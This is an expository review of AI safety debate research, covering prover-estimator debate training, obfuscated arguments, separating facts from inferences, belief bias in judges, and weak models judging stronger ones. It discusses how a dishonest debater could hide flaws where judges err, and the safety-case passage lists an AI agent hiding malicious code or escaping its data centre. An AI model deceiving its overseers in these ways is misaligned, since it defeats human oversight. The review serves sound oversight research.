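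In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They replaced the human judge with the stronger models GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, taking a majority vote over repeated checks.

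Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. After every round, the researchers trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning only every fifth round, to give the estimator time to adapt. This follows the theoretical paper's advice to update the estimator several times for each change to the prover.

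Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of the prover's distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the final subclaim had little to do with the one above it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

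Guan and Hou blame the failure on a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn from training, and they argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the prover couldn't write relevant subclaims, which left the estimator little to learn from, and it changed too little to show where the game's incentives lead. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't test hidden flaws, which are the reason for using this protocol. The result does show that small models don't learn the game just by playing it. Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator on good decompositions, then letting the two models adapt to each other.

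### Which arguments are stable?

Beth Barnes admired the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that a judge could always have been safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that the difficulty was recognising the honest ones among them. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change views much. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, questioned this because many people may not have realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

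The protocols exclude most mathematical proofs, because a proof usually needs every step. A proof with a thousand steps has a ρ of about 1,000 if Alice lists them all at once. Splitting it into a tree doesn't help, because the sensitivities of the levels multiply. Mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that any error shows up in many places, which would provide plenty of redundancy. But Irving noted that Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims, and she may have no way to answer the re-encoded questions.

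The contract example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to motivate debate has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues repeat the example and require every passage to be correct, so one bad comma among a thousand passages makes the overall verdict wrong. Their method for robust procedures would be unlikely to find that comma.

Scientific and legal conclusions often rest on several lines of evidence and can hold even if some of them fail. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the original definition of stability, a stable argument is always possible given enough independent evidence. They didn't know how often such evidence exists, or whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of argument. She also mentioned that stable arguments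 may not exist when an AI system has learned to translate a language without any translated examples.

Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau admitted it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

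Many practical arguments combine both kinds of structure. Suppose a drug should be approved only if it works, is safe and can be manufactured reliably. Suppose also that each claim needs support from more than half of a large set of studies. If Alice says that all the studies are favourable, ρ is 3 at the top level and about 2 below it, and Bob catches a false answer about one time in six. Debate can therefore handle an argument with a few essential claims if there is redundant evidence for each. For claims that require a proof, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters write it in Lean, so that a computer can check every step and the debate can focus on the uncertain evidence.

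## Whether to separate factual claims from inferences

Having a computer check the inferences while a debate deals with the uncertain evidence is one way to separate facts from inferences. But "separating" can mean three different things:

- Separate notation: an argument lists its factual claims and its inferences as different kinds of object, with different rules for attacking them.
- Separate questions: the judge considers one at a time, for example "Did this happen?" or "If it happened, does that follow?"
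- Separate checkers: one person or machine rules on the factual claims and another rules on the inferences.

A debate can separate factual claims from inferences in its notation, in the questions put to the judge, or in who checks them, and it need not do all three. Harth's model has no separate notation, because an implication is another statement in the list. But the judge does get separate questions, since Bob points to a single item and the judge rules only on that item. The model has one judge, though a similar debate could send different items to different judges. Doubly-efficient debate has separate checkers, because people answer the questions put to the oracle and a computer or a clerk can check the rest.

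### Harth's case against separate notation

Harth's view that there is no sharp line between implications and other statements rests on three premises:

- A claim that feels factual is often about what follows from what. "There are infinitely many primes" sounds like a fact about numbers, but it follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about it is technically about nothing but implications.
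- People can dispute an implication and argue for it, as they can with any other claim.
- All that matters about an item is how hard the judge finds it to verify. A hard implication helps Bob exactly as much as an equally hard fact.

These premises fit mathematics well. An example from Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* helps test whether they fit elsewhere. ASPIC+ is a framework for building formal systems that determine which arguments survive criticism. In the example, some joggers think they see John in Holland Park, London. Jan tells them that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. They then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend, so Jan has a reason to lie. The table compares three statements based on this story with a theorem.

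| Statement | Does it follow from axioms? | An inference from it | How someone could dispute the inference | What would make the statement easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem: there are infinitely many primes | Yes | Some prime has more than a billion digits | By asking why, until Alice adds that only finitely many numbers have a billion digits or fewer | A simpler proof |
| Observation: the joggers saw a man they took for John | No | John was in Holland Park | By arguing that they mistook a stranger for him | Hearing from each jogger |
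| Quotation: Jan said that he met John in Amsterdam | No | John was in Amsterdam | By showing that Jan has a reason to lie | A recording of Jan |
| Rule of thumb: witnesses usually tell the truth | No | Jan told the truth | By showing that Jan is an exception | Figures on how often witnesses lie |

Only the theorem follows from axioms. Reasoning from first principles cannot establish where John was, so the premise about axioms fails for most subjects that people debate.

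People can argue about implications in every row. Jan did say that he met John, and witnesses do usually tell the truth. The problem is the step from these two statements to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam, which Bob attacks by pointing out that Jan and John are friends.

ASPIC+ uses separate notation, but it is still close to Harth's position. Its inference rules are not statements in the language of the arguments, so nobody can deny one directly. Modgil and Prakken therefore allow each rule that has exceptions to have a name. The name is a statement that the rule applies, and an opponent attacks the step by arguing that this statement is false. Deductive rules have no such names, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must accept its conclusion.

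Modgil and Prakken also consider an alternative in which every rule is deductive and the arguer adds a premise such as "normally, witnesses speak the truth". This is close to what Harth does with implication statements. They object that some logicians think the alternative leads to counterintuitive results, and that it is less like how people argue. Neither objection is evidence that a judge would make more mistakes with it.

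The premise about difficulty is enough to predict who wins in front of a given judge, but not to decide how to check an item. A simpler proof makes a theorem easier to verify, but if the judge doubts what the joggers saw, no explanation from Alice can replace their testimony. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, two debaters disagree about a complex change to a program and narrow their dispute to which version of a software library the live system uses. A judge who can look up the version doesn't have to understand the change, but without access to the system, even a judge who understands the change perfectly might be unable to settle the dispute.

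Harth's model could allow for this by giving each item a separate difficulty for each available checker and sending it to the checker for which it is easiest. The model would still treat facts and implications as the same kind of object. The useful distinction between items would be which checker they suit.

A later post by Harth, *Intuition*, gives another reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between factual claims and inferences. Harth argues that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of most of the steps, and that they speak of intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards. Most adults remember that 8 × 5 is 40, while a child might have to add five eights. The same statement can therefore be a remembered fact for one judge and a conclusion reached by inference for another. At a leaf, the judge has to recognise that something is true or that something follows,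 and Alice can't break that recognition into smaller parts.

### The Tortoise as judge

Harth's implication statements resemble the premises that Lewis Carroll's Tortoise kept asking Achilles to write down, and philosophers disagree about whether adding such premises does any harm. Plumer argues in *The non-existence of “inference claims”* that no argument contains the claim that its premises support its conclusion. In Plumer's view, people who argue "A, so B" just infer B. They would contradict themselves if they denied that A supports B, but believing that it does doesn't make this claim part of their argument. Plumer thinks that if every argument included such a claim, each would need infinitely many premises.

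Botting (2021) replies in *The Necessary Existence of Inference-Claims* that the extra premise is harmless. Someone who argues "P, so Q" may be committed to the longer argument "P, and if P then Q, so Q" but isn't making it, so the longer argument doesn't need an extra premise of its own. *Reasoning without regress* (2019) examines several other solutions, which require reasoners to believe or somehow take it that their premises support their conclusion, and finds them all unsatisfactory.

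The rules of a debate determine when the argument stops, so a debate doesn't need to settle how people reason. Suppose the Tortoise is the judge in Harth's game. Alice supports Z with A, B and C, where C is the statement that A and B imply Z. Bob has to point to one of the three. If the Tortoise accepts them as readily as it does in the dialogue, Alice wins whichever one Bob chooses. She wins even if the Tortoise still declines to believe Z, because under the rules her answer stands once the judge accepts the disputed statement.

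A more stubborn judge might refuse to accept any implication. In Harth's terms, *D*<sub>0</sub>, the set of statements that the judge can verify directly, would then contain no implications. Since every explanation includes an implication, no explanation could consist entirely of items in *D*<sub>0</sub>. *D*<sub>1</sub> and every later set would then be the same as *D*<sub>0</sub>, and Alice could win only with answers that the judge could verify without her. The regress does not undermine the model as long as the judge can recognise some implications directly, a requirement similar to a formal system's need for at least one inference rule.

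Plumer also points out that adding the implication as a premise makes any argument valid, even a bad one. For example, Alice could write "Jan has red hair; if Jan has red hair, John was in Amsterdam; so John was in Amsterdam." Bob can dispute the second statement, but a computer that checks only the argument's form will approve it. A machine check is useful only if Alice has to derive the implication from rules the machine already has, instead of listing it as a premise.

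### What separation can add

A judge who asks only whether each statement is true can miss a bad inference that leads to a true conclusion. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, discusses an example by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in which someone claims that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks, "What do you have to go on?", the person answers that Harry was born in Bermuda, which Toulmin calls the grounds. When the challenger then asks, "How do you get there?", the person gives the warrant, a general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. The rule has exceptions, such as people with no British parent.

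Suppose neither of Harry's parents was British, but Harry became a British subject later in life. The grounds and the claim are both true, but the inference is bad. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for a sister who was also born in Bermuda but never applied to become a British subject. If developers reward Alice for this argument, they encourage reasoning that will fail in other cases.

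Suppose the judge is asked whether "Harry was born in Bermuda" implies "Harry is a British subject." The judge has to decide whether Harry's birthplace is a good reason to believe he is a British subject, leaving aside whether he is one. If the judge instead reads "implies" as in formal logic, the inference passes whenever its conclusion is true, so the question doesn't reveal the problem.

Facts and inferences can also need different evidence. A birth certificate would support the statement about Harry's birth, while Toulmin supports the warrant with the British Nationality Acts. A clerk could check the certificate, and a lawyer could check the law. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll imagines two readers. One accepts that Z follows from A and B but doubts A and B, and the other accepts A and B but doubts that Z follows. More evidence for A and B could help the first reader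 but not the second.

Critics of Toulmin said that in practice people can't reliably tell factual claims from inferences. Hitchcock tried it on 50 arguments chosen at random from books in a university library and had difficulty with only one. This is encouraging, but Hitchcock is an expert with a theory to defend, and the writers were not trying to disguise their inferences from a judge.

Wording alone doesn't show whether a statement is a factual claim or a rule of inference. "All the children in this class have been vaccinated" can report what a school nurse found, or it can serve as a rule for drawing conclusions about any child in the class. Hitchcock shows that even a statement about one person, such as "Harry was born in Bermuda", is logically equivalent to a general rule. Labels therefore have to record each statement's role in the argument.

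A general warrant can give Bob more to attack than one of Harth's implication statements. In another of Hitchcock's examples, someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. Harth's implication statement would cover only this case. A warrant might be that anything no more dangerous than something legal should be legal, and Bob could look for counterexamples to that. But many warrants would fit the same argument, so Alice could switch to a narrower one whenever Bob found a counterexample, unless the rules required her to choose one in advance.

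In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and colleagues diagram a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. They use different shapes for claims and for the arguments that connect them, but they also write down reasons for their inferences as claims. If the subclaims don't logically imply a claim, the writer must add a "side-claim" explaining why they are enough to support it.

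For example, they divide the harm an AI research agent might do into three threats: it could produce false research papers, hide malicious code in its output or escape from its data centre. The side-claim is that this list includes every relevant threat. It supports an inference, but it is also a claim about the world, so experts would have to support it by looking for other threats, which a proof checker could not do. In the coin argument in which every leaf is an implication, the implications are also claims about the world, because whether each one is true depends on how the coins landed.

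### Who should check what: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A sound argument has 40 factual claims and 20 inferences, and its conclusion needs all of them. The judge wrongly rejects a factual claim 2% of the time and an inference 10% of the time, and each mistake is independent of the others. If the judge checks everything, the chance of making no mistakes is

0.98<sup>40</sup> × 0.90<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.446 × 0.122 ≈ 0.054.

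The chance of at least one mistake is therefore about 95%. In a debate, the judge checks only one leaf. Bob picks an inference because the judge is worse at those, so the chance of a mistake is 10%.

If a checker that never makes mistakes takes over the inferences, the chance of at least one mistake in a full check falls to about 55%. In a debate, Bob's best choice is a factual claim, and the chance of a mistake is 2%. The table includes some other arrangements.

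| Arrangement | At least one mistake if people and machines check everything | A mistake on the one leaf that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 95% | 10% |
| Two judges with the same error rates, one for facts and one for inferences | 95% | 10% |
| Error-free checker for the inferences | 55% | 2% |
| Error-free checker for the facts | 88% | 10% |
| One better judge, with a 2% error rate on everything | 70% | 2% |

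Dividing the work between two equally fallible judges achieves nothing, because the gain comes from having a better checker. A single judge with a 2% error rate on everything does as well in the debate as the arrangement with an error-free inference checker. Separation is worthwhile when the better checker can do only part of the job, and in a debate that has to be the part where the judge is weakest. An error-free fact-checker makes no difference because Bob picks an inference instead.

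If Alice is defending a false answer, the danger is that the judge will accept a false leaf. With the same error rates, her best option is to hide the flaw in an inference if people check the inferences. If a perfect machine checks them, her best option is to hide it in a factual claim.

The figures for debate also depend on Bob knowing only the judge's average error rates. If he could predict every mistake the judge would make, he would win whenever there was at least one to exploit. His chance of defeating the sound argument would then rise from 10% to 95% with one judge for everything, and from 2% to 55% with an error-free inference checker. Real debaters would probably fall in between, but the theoretical models predict that they will become good at anticipating human judgments, so the 10% and 2% figures may be too low.

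### The cost of translation

Before a computer can check an inference, someone has to translate it into a formal language, and people have to check the translation.

Suppose each of the 20 inferences needs its own translation and people misjudge 5% of the translations. Even with an error-free machine, the chance of at least one mistake in a full check is about 84%, and Bob now has a 5% chance of winning by disputing a translation. If people misjudge 10% of the translations, the figures return to 95% and 10%, the same as without the machine.

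Translation works better when many inferences share a few definitions. If people have to check only five definitions and misjudge 5% of them, the chance of at least one mistake in a full check is about 66%. In a debate it is still 5%, because Bob needs to dispute only one definition. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case, since people would have little to read while the machine checked millions of lines.

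A proof checker would help little with the argument about John. It could check that if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London, but few people would get that wrong. They are much more likely to make a mistake about whether to trust Jan, and the checker can't help with that unless someone gives it a rule for when friends lie.

Separate checkers also save less effort in a debate than in a full check, because a debate may need only one judgment anyway. They can still make that judgment easier, since a computer can instantly check a calculation that Bob disputes. The expert then has to be available only for disputes that need one. Developers have to weigh this saving against the work of writing the formal versions, including those that Bob never disputes.

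### Truths that are hard to argue for and falsehoods that aren't

Even perfect checkers can't help when experts or AI systems know an answer by instinct but have no convincing argument for it. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem in AI research, where it can be hard to give a deductive argument for a plan or for a researcher's taste in problems.

Harth's post quotes Rohin Shah on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could immediately see the answer to a very difficult problem. When asked how, he said he had thought the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) and then asked himself which one. This explanation gives a judge no fact to look up and no inference to check. Someone may later find a proof of a mathematical answer, but might never find one for a correct hunch about which experiment to run.

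Buhl and colleagues are more worried that some false claims may have convincing deductive arguments. Alice could define a term differently in different subclaims, as in the argument that counts 5 twice among the primes up to 10. More checking wouldn't necessarily expose this. They compare debate with an ideal but infeasible process in which people judge every path through the argument. Even then, people could miss the change of meaning if they judged only the leaf at the end of each path.

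Using separate checkers for factual claims and inferences would make a change in a word's meaning even harder to notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent such changes, although cross-examination can, and Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two. Lean prevents them within a formal proof, because each term in the finished proof refers to one fixed definition. Alice could still exploit an ambiguous word when translating the argument into Lean, so the people who check the translation need to see every place where she uses the word.

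Judges' systematic errors are a further problem, because Buhl and colleagues expect only random errors to average out during training. They suggest holding trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the judges' decisions against the right answers, though judges may make different mistakes on other subjects. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Separate notation would be useful even if Harth is right that there is no sharp line between facts and inferences, because researchers could label each leaf as one or the other and measure how often judges go wrong on each.

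## Experiments on judging single steps and long arguments

A direct test of whether it helps to judge facts and inferences separately would give the same arguments to two groups of judges. One group would judge facts and inferences together, the other would judge them separately, and researchers would count each group's mistakes. The closest experiments used language models to check solutions to maths and logic problems, and varied how much of a solution the model could use when it judged a step. Other experiments provide only indirect evidence, because they show what kinds of mistakes judges make but don't compare the two methods.

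### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

Asking judges about an inference separately helps only if they assess the inference itself. When people are asked whether a conclusion follows, their answers often depend partly on whether they believe it. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to accept invalid inferences with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

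The classic experiments are by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. One of their arguments was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. If cheap cigarettes were harmless and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of argument when they had to judge only whether the conclusion followed.

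| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in both columns, so logic did make a difference. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Trippas and colleagues (2018) later reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability mainly makes people readier to say "valid". It does not, in general, change how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

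In a debate, this bias would help a dishonest Alice who places her bad inference just below a claim the judge already believes, and hurt an honest Alice who argues for a surprising truth. The judge in the 2018 paper who had never heard of a functor has some protection, because they have no prior opinion about the conclusion to sway them.

Language models have a similar bias. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026) tested two models from 2024 on syllogisms, which are short arguments like the one about cigarettes. When the problems were in ordinary sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 95.6% right if letters replaced the subject matter, 85.8% if the content was plausible and 79.2% if it was implausible. GPT-4o-mini fell from 82.2% with letters to 56.7% with implausible content. Diagrams didn't reduce the drop for either model.

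Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the conclusion was "No birds are cows". The premises didn't support it, because some mammals could fail to be birds even if some birds were cows. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the obvious truth of the conclusion for a logical connection to the premises. A judge's explanation can therefore look like a check of the inference when the judge has only recognised that the conclusion is true.

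Models may do better with longer reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) measured a related problem, confirmation bias, by giving models new evidence that conflicted with their earlier beliefs. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but an extended thinking mode suppressed it in one model, Qwen3-32B.

AI judges might share other human weaknesses. In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models 383 problems for which a psychological theory predicts a specific human mistake. More capable models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers matched the predicted mistakes, with a modest correlation of 0.36. Belief bias can't explain this trend, because the problems were about invented things such as an alchemist's magical substances. If the trend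 holds for newer models, replacing a human judge with an AI judge won't necessarily remove the errors that debaters could exploit.

One remedy is to remove an argument's subject matter before checking the inference. SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, included a task that rewarded systems for judging syllogisms accurately and for a low "content effect". *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) defines this as the influence of believability on a system's answers, with zero meaning no influence. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that reduced each argument to its bare structure and analysed it with fixed rules, which substantially lowered the content effect.

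This is a strong kind of separation, because the checker never learns what the argument is about. It works for syllogisms because their validity depends only on their form. But suppose the argument is that John was in Amsterdam because Jan said he met John there. If letters replace the names, the checker can't consider that Jan and John are friends, which is the main reason to doubt the inference.

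### Steps that inherit an error

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a maths problem that leads to the equation *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, which has the solution *x* = 14. In the example, a model makes two mistakes and reaches a different answer.

| Line | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 3/5 | The model miscopied 2/5 as 3/5 |
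| 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 | It doesn't follow from the line above, which gives 9*x* − 21 |
| *x* = 5 | It follows from the line above but inherits the errors |

The top line contains a factual error, and the middle line is a bad inference. The last line is false because it inherits an earlier error, but its own inference is valid. A judge who confuses inherited errors with bad steps could give the win to the wrong debater, as with the final gate in the debate about the committee's votes.

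Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether models could make this distinction. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. The model checks the step for mathematical errors by itself, then checks whether it is logically consistent with its premises. It doesn't see the rest of the solution.
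3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program marks the step as having an inherited error.

For comparison, the same models read the whole solution up to each step and chose a label for the step directly. The table shows how often they correctly labelled steps from incorrect solutions to school maths problems.

| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Steps wrong in themselves | Steps with an inherited error |
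|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Models that read the whole solution missed nearly all the inherited errors. The separate checks found many more of them, and more of the original errors too. But the experiment both gave the models less to read and had a program, instead of the models, trace errors from one step to the next. The biggest gains were in the last column, where the program made the final decision, so narrower context can't explain all of the improvement. The smaller gains on original errors are better evidence that narrow questions help.

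The method also made models more likely to reject good steps. On entirely correct solutions to the school problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 65%, though GPT-4o improved slightly. On correct solutions to harder competition problems, the 70B model fell from 96% to 78%. These false alarms would be a problem in a debate if Bob could predict them.

Someone also has to identify the premises correctly. GPT-4o found 94% of them in the school problems and 90% in the competition problems. A missing premise can make a good step look unsupported, while an extra one does little harm. In a debate, Alice would list the premises herself, and she would have a strong incentive to include all the ones she needs.

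Mukherjee and colleagues also found that errors they planted in correct solutions were easier to detect than errors that models made naturally. When GPT-4o read whole solutions to the school problems, it labelled 75% of steps correctly if the errors were planted and 54% if they were natural. Experiments that rely on planted errors may therefore overstate judges' accuracy.

You and colleagues separate facts from inferences more strictly. They divide a chain of reasoning into base claims, which the problem supplies, and derived claims, which the model adds. They assume that someone else has already verified the base claims. Their method, called ARES, then works through the chain:

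1. Start with a set that contains the base claims.
2. Ask a language model how likely it is that the claims in the set support the next derived claim.
3. Add that claim to the set with the same probability. For example, a claim with a probability of 0.85 goes in 85% of the time.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times and average the probabilities for each claim.

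Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of entering the set, and the next claim has 80% support if the first is in the set and no support otherwise. The second claim then scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so doubt about one step carries over to the steps that depend on it.

The number of repetitions needed for a chain of *m* derived claims is

*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in any score and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For ten derived claims, an error of at most 0.1 and 90% confidence, *N* is 265. This guarantee covers only the averaging. If the language model is wrong about which claims support which, more repetitions will give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

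You and colleagues report macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on sound and unsound claims. On artificial chains made of abstract rules, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 with ARES and 0.63 when it judged the whole chain at once. Its score with ARES stayed at 0.89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while its scores with the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The advantage almost disappeared on more natural reasoning. On one set of maths solutions, ARES scored 0.640, against 0.643 for judging the whole chain. On a set of long reasoning chains, ARES scored 0.708, against 0.699 for a method that treated all earlier claims as premises. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES did worse than some simpler methods on the same long chains. You and colleagues explain that natural chains contain few inherited errors, and that the people who labelled the chains didn't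 always mark those errors.

ARES also doesn't distinguish a bad step from a valid one that relies on an earlier error. In one artificial chain, the model used a rule that didn't exist to derive a symbol, then correctly applied a real rule to that symbol. Both steps scored 0. These scores help a reader decide which results to believe, but a judge ruling on Bob's challenge needs to know that only the earlier step was a mistake.

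### One reader for each step

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tried a similar division of labour with people. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

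Participants judged each step without seeing the other steps. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was.

Ought combined the answers with a weakest-link rule, which counted a claim as true only if every step in its tree seemed valid. The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The trees averaged about four steps each, with seven or eight ratings per step.

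Without a supporting argument, participants were only guessing. They gave true and false claims the same median probability of 50%, and in a separate test they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. With full trees and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, because it wanted to accept very few false claims. A step passed only if its lowest rating, or one close to it, was above 23%. An average tree received 32 ratings, and a single very low one could make it fail, which helps explain why 14 true claims were rejected. Accuracy dropped to 55% when each step's median rating had to exceed 75%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step and tended to rate even false claims as more likely true than not.

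Ought also examined the nine false claims accepted under a more moderate setting. In eight cases, participants had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic approach to history, and nothing in the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics.

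The judges only had to consider whether the subclaims supported the claim, and they still missed the gap. The opposing expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation would state that the claim didn't follow from the subclaims. In the physics debates, by contrast, debaters could object to the structure of an argument. Ought proposed letting opponents write their own objections, but had not tested this.

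Other mistakes happened because participants saw too little of the review. To support the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted the reviewer calling the characters "rich kids". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. This was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quotation. Removing context helped the models that checked maths because each step depended on a few explicit premises, but the meaning of a sentence in a film review can depend on the tone of the rest of the review.

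The moderate setting also rejected twelve true claims. In six cases the evidence was indirect, such as two paragraphs of description that made a film sound innovative without saying so. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

The experiment shows that people can sometimes judge an argument when none of them sees all of it. Ought didn't test whether this works better than having one person read the whole argument, and it didn't report separate error rates for the two kinds of question. Trees with subclaims did slightly better than a simpler version that supported the main claim directly with quotations, but the difference was too small to show that splitting the argument further had helped.

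### Leaving an argument's structure to a machine

Checking some properties of an argument doesn't require a judge. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared a simple checking program with a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The comparison used 112 short texts that people had turned into argument graphs, in which points are claims and arrows show which claims support which.

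They added one defect at a time to produce 404 faulty graphs. In some, they deleted a required piece of information or gave two items the same identifier. In others, an arrow led to a claim that didn't exist, or claims supported each other in a circle. Circular support would be a serious problem in a debate, because Alice could defend one claim with a second and the second with the first, without ever reaching anything the judge could check.

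The model found all the duplicate identifiers and missing claims, and at least 96% of the other defects in at least one of three attempts. The program found every defect, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had built it to check for exactly these problems.

The model objected to 11 of the 112 graphs with no defects, or about 10%, while the program objected to none. The model objected more often when a graph included an exception, which is a premise that blocks an argument. It sometimes misread such a premise as one meant to support the argument. On about 6% of the graphs, the model gave different verdicts when it saw the same graph again. The model took almost three seconds per graph, and the program took about a thousandth of a second.

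These graphs were small, with three to ten points and planted defects, so the model might do worse on long arguments with natural mistakes. The program would keep its advantages, but it can check only rules that someone has written down. When the same model built its own graphs, it had to name the type of each argument without a list of allowed names. In 24 of the 112 graphs, it entered something that wasn't a type of argument. Neither checker could catch this because nobody had specified what counted as correct.

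Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact checks on every argument and using language models only for what remains, such as whether the graph matches the meaning of the text. This supports using separate checkers, though it divides the work between structure and meaning. The exact checks would accept an argument with a valid graph even if it contained a false fact or an unreasonable inference.

### Judges who accept the solver's framing

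In the next group of experiments, a weaker model judges the work of a stronger one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had the stronger model solve programming problems or logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver had to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The same strong model then played a critic that agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the solver and critic each argued their case to the judge. For comparison, judges also heard from the solver alone.

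The table shows how accurate the judges were and how often they checked something themselves, such as by tracing a program or testing a rule. The figures for checking come from samples of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Task | Accuracy, solver alone | Accuracy, with critic | Did own checking, solver alone | Did own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 91.7% | 88% | 91% |
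| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 80.5% | 87.9% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 81.9% | 83.1% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 76.4% | 77.6% | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped the top three judges, mostly by getting them to reject wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles without help, but with a critic it judged more than nine in ten solutions correctly. The other two judges hardly improved. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

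Judges who wrongly accepted a puzzle solution nearly always did so because they took the solver's rule for granted. They checked whether the solution fitted the rule, but not whether the rule was right. This accounted for 89% to 100% of wrong acceptances, depending on the judge and format. In the debates with a critic, these acceptances made up 8.3% of Gemini's verdicts and 18.5% of Opus's.

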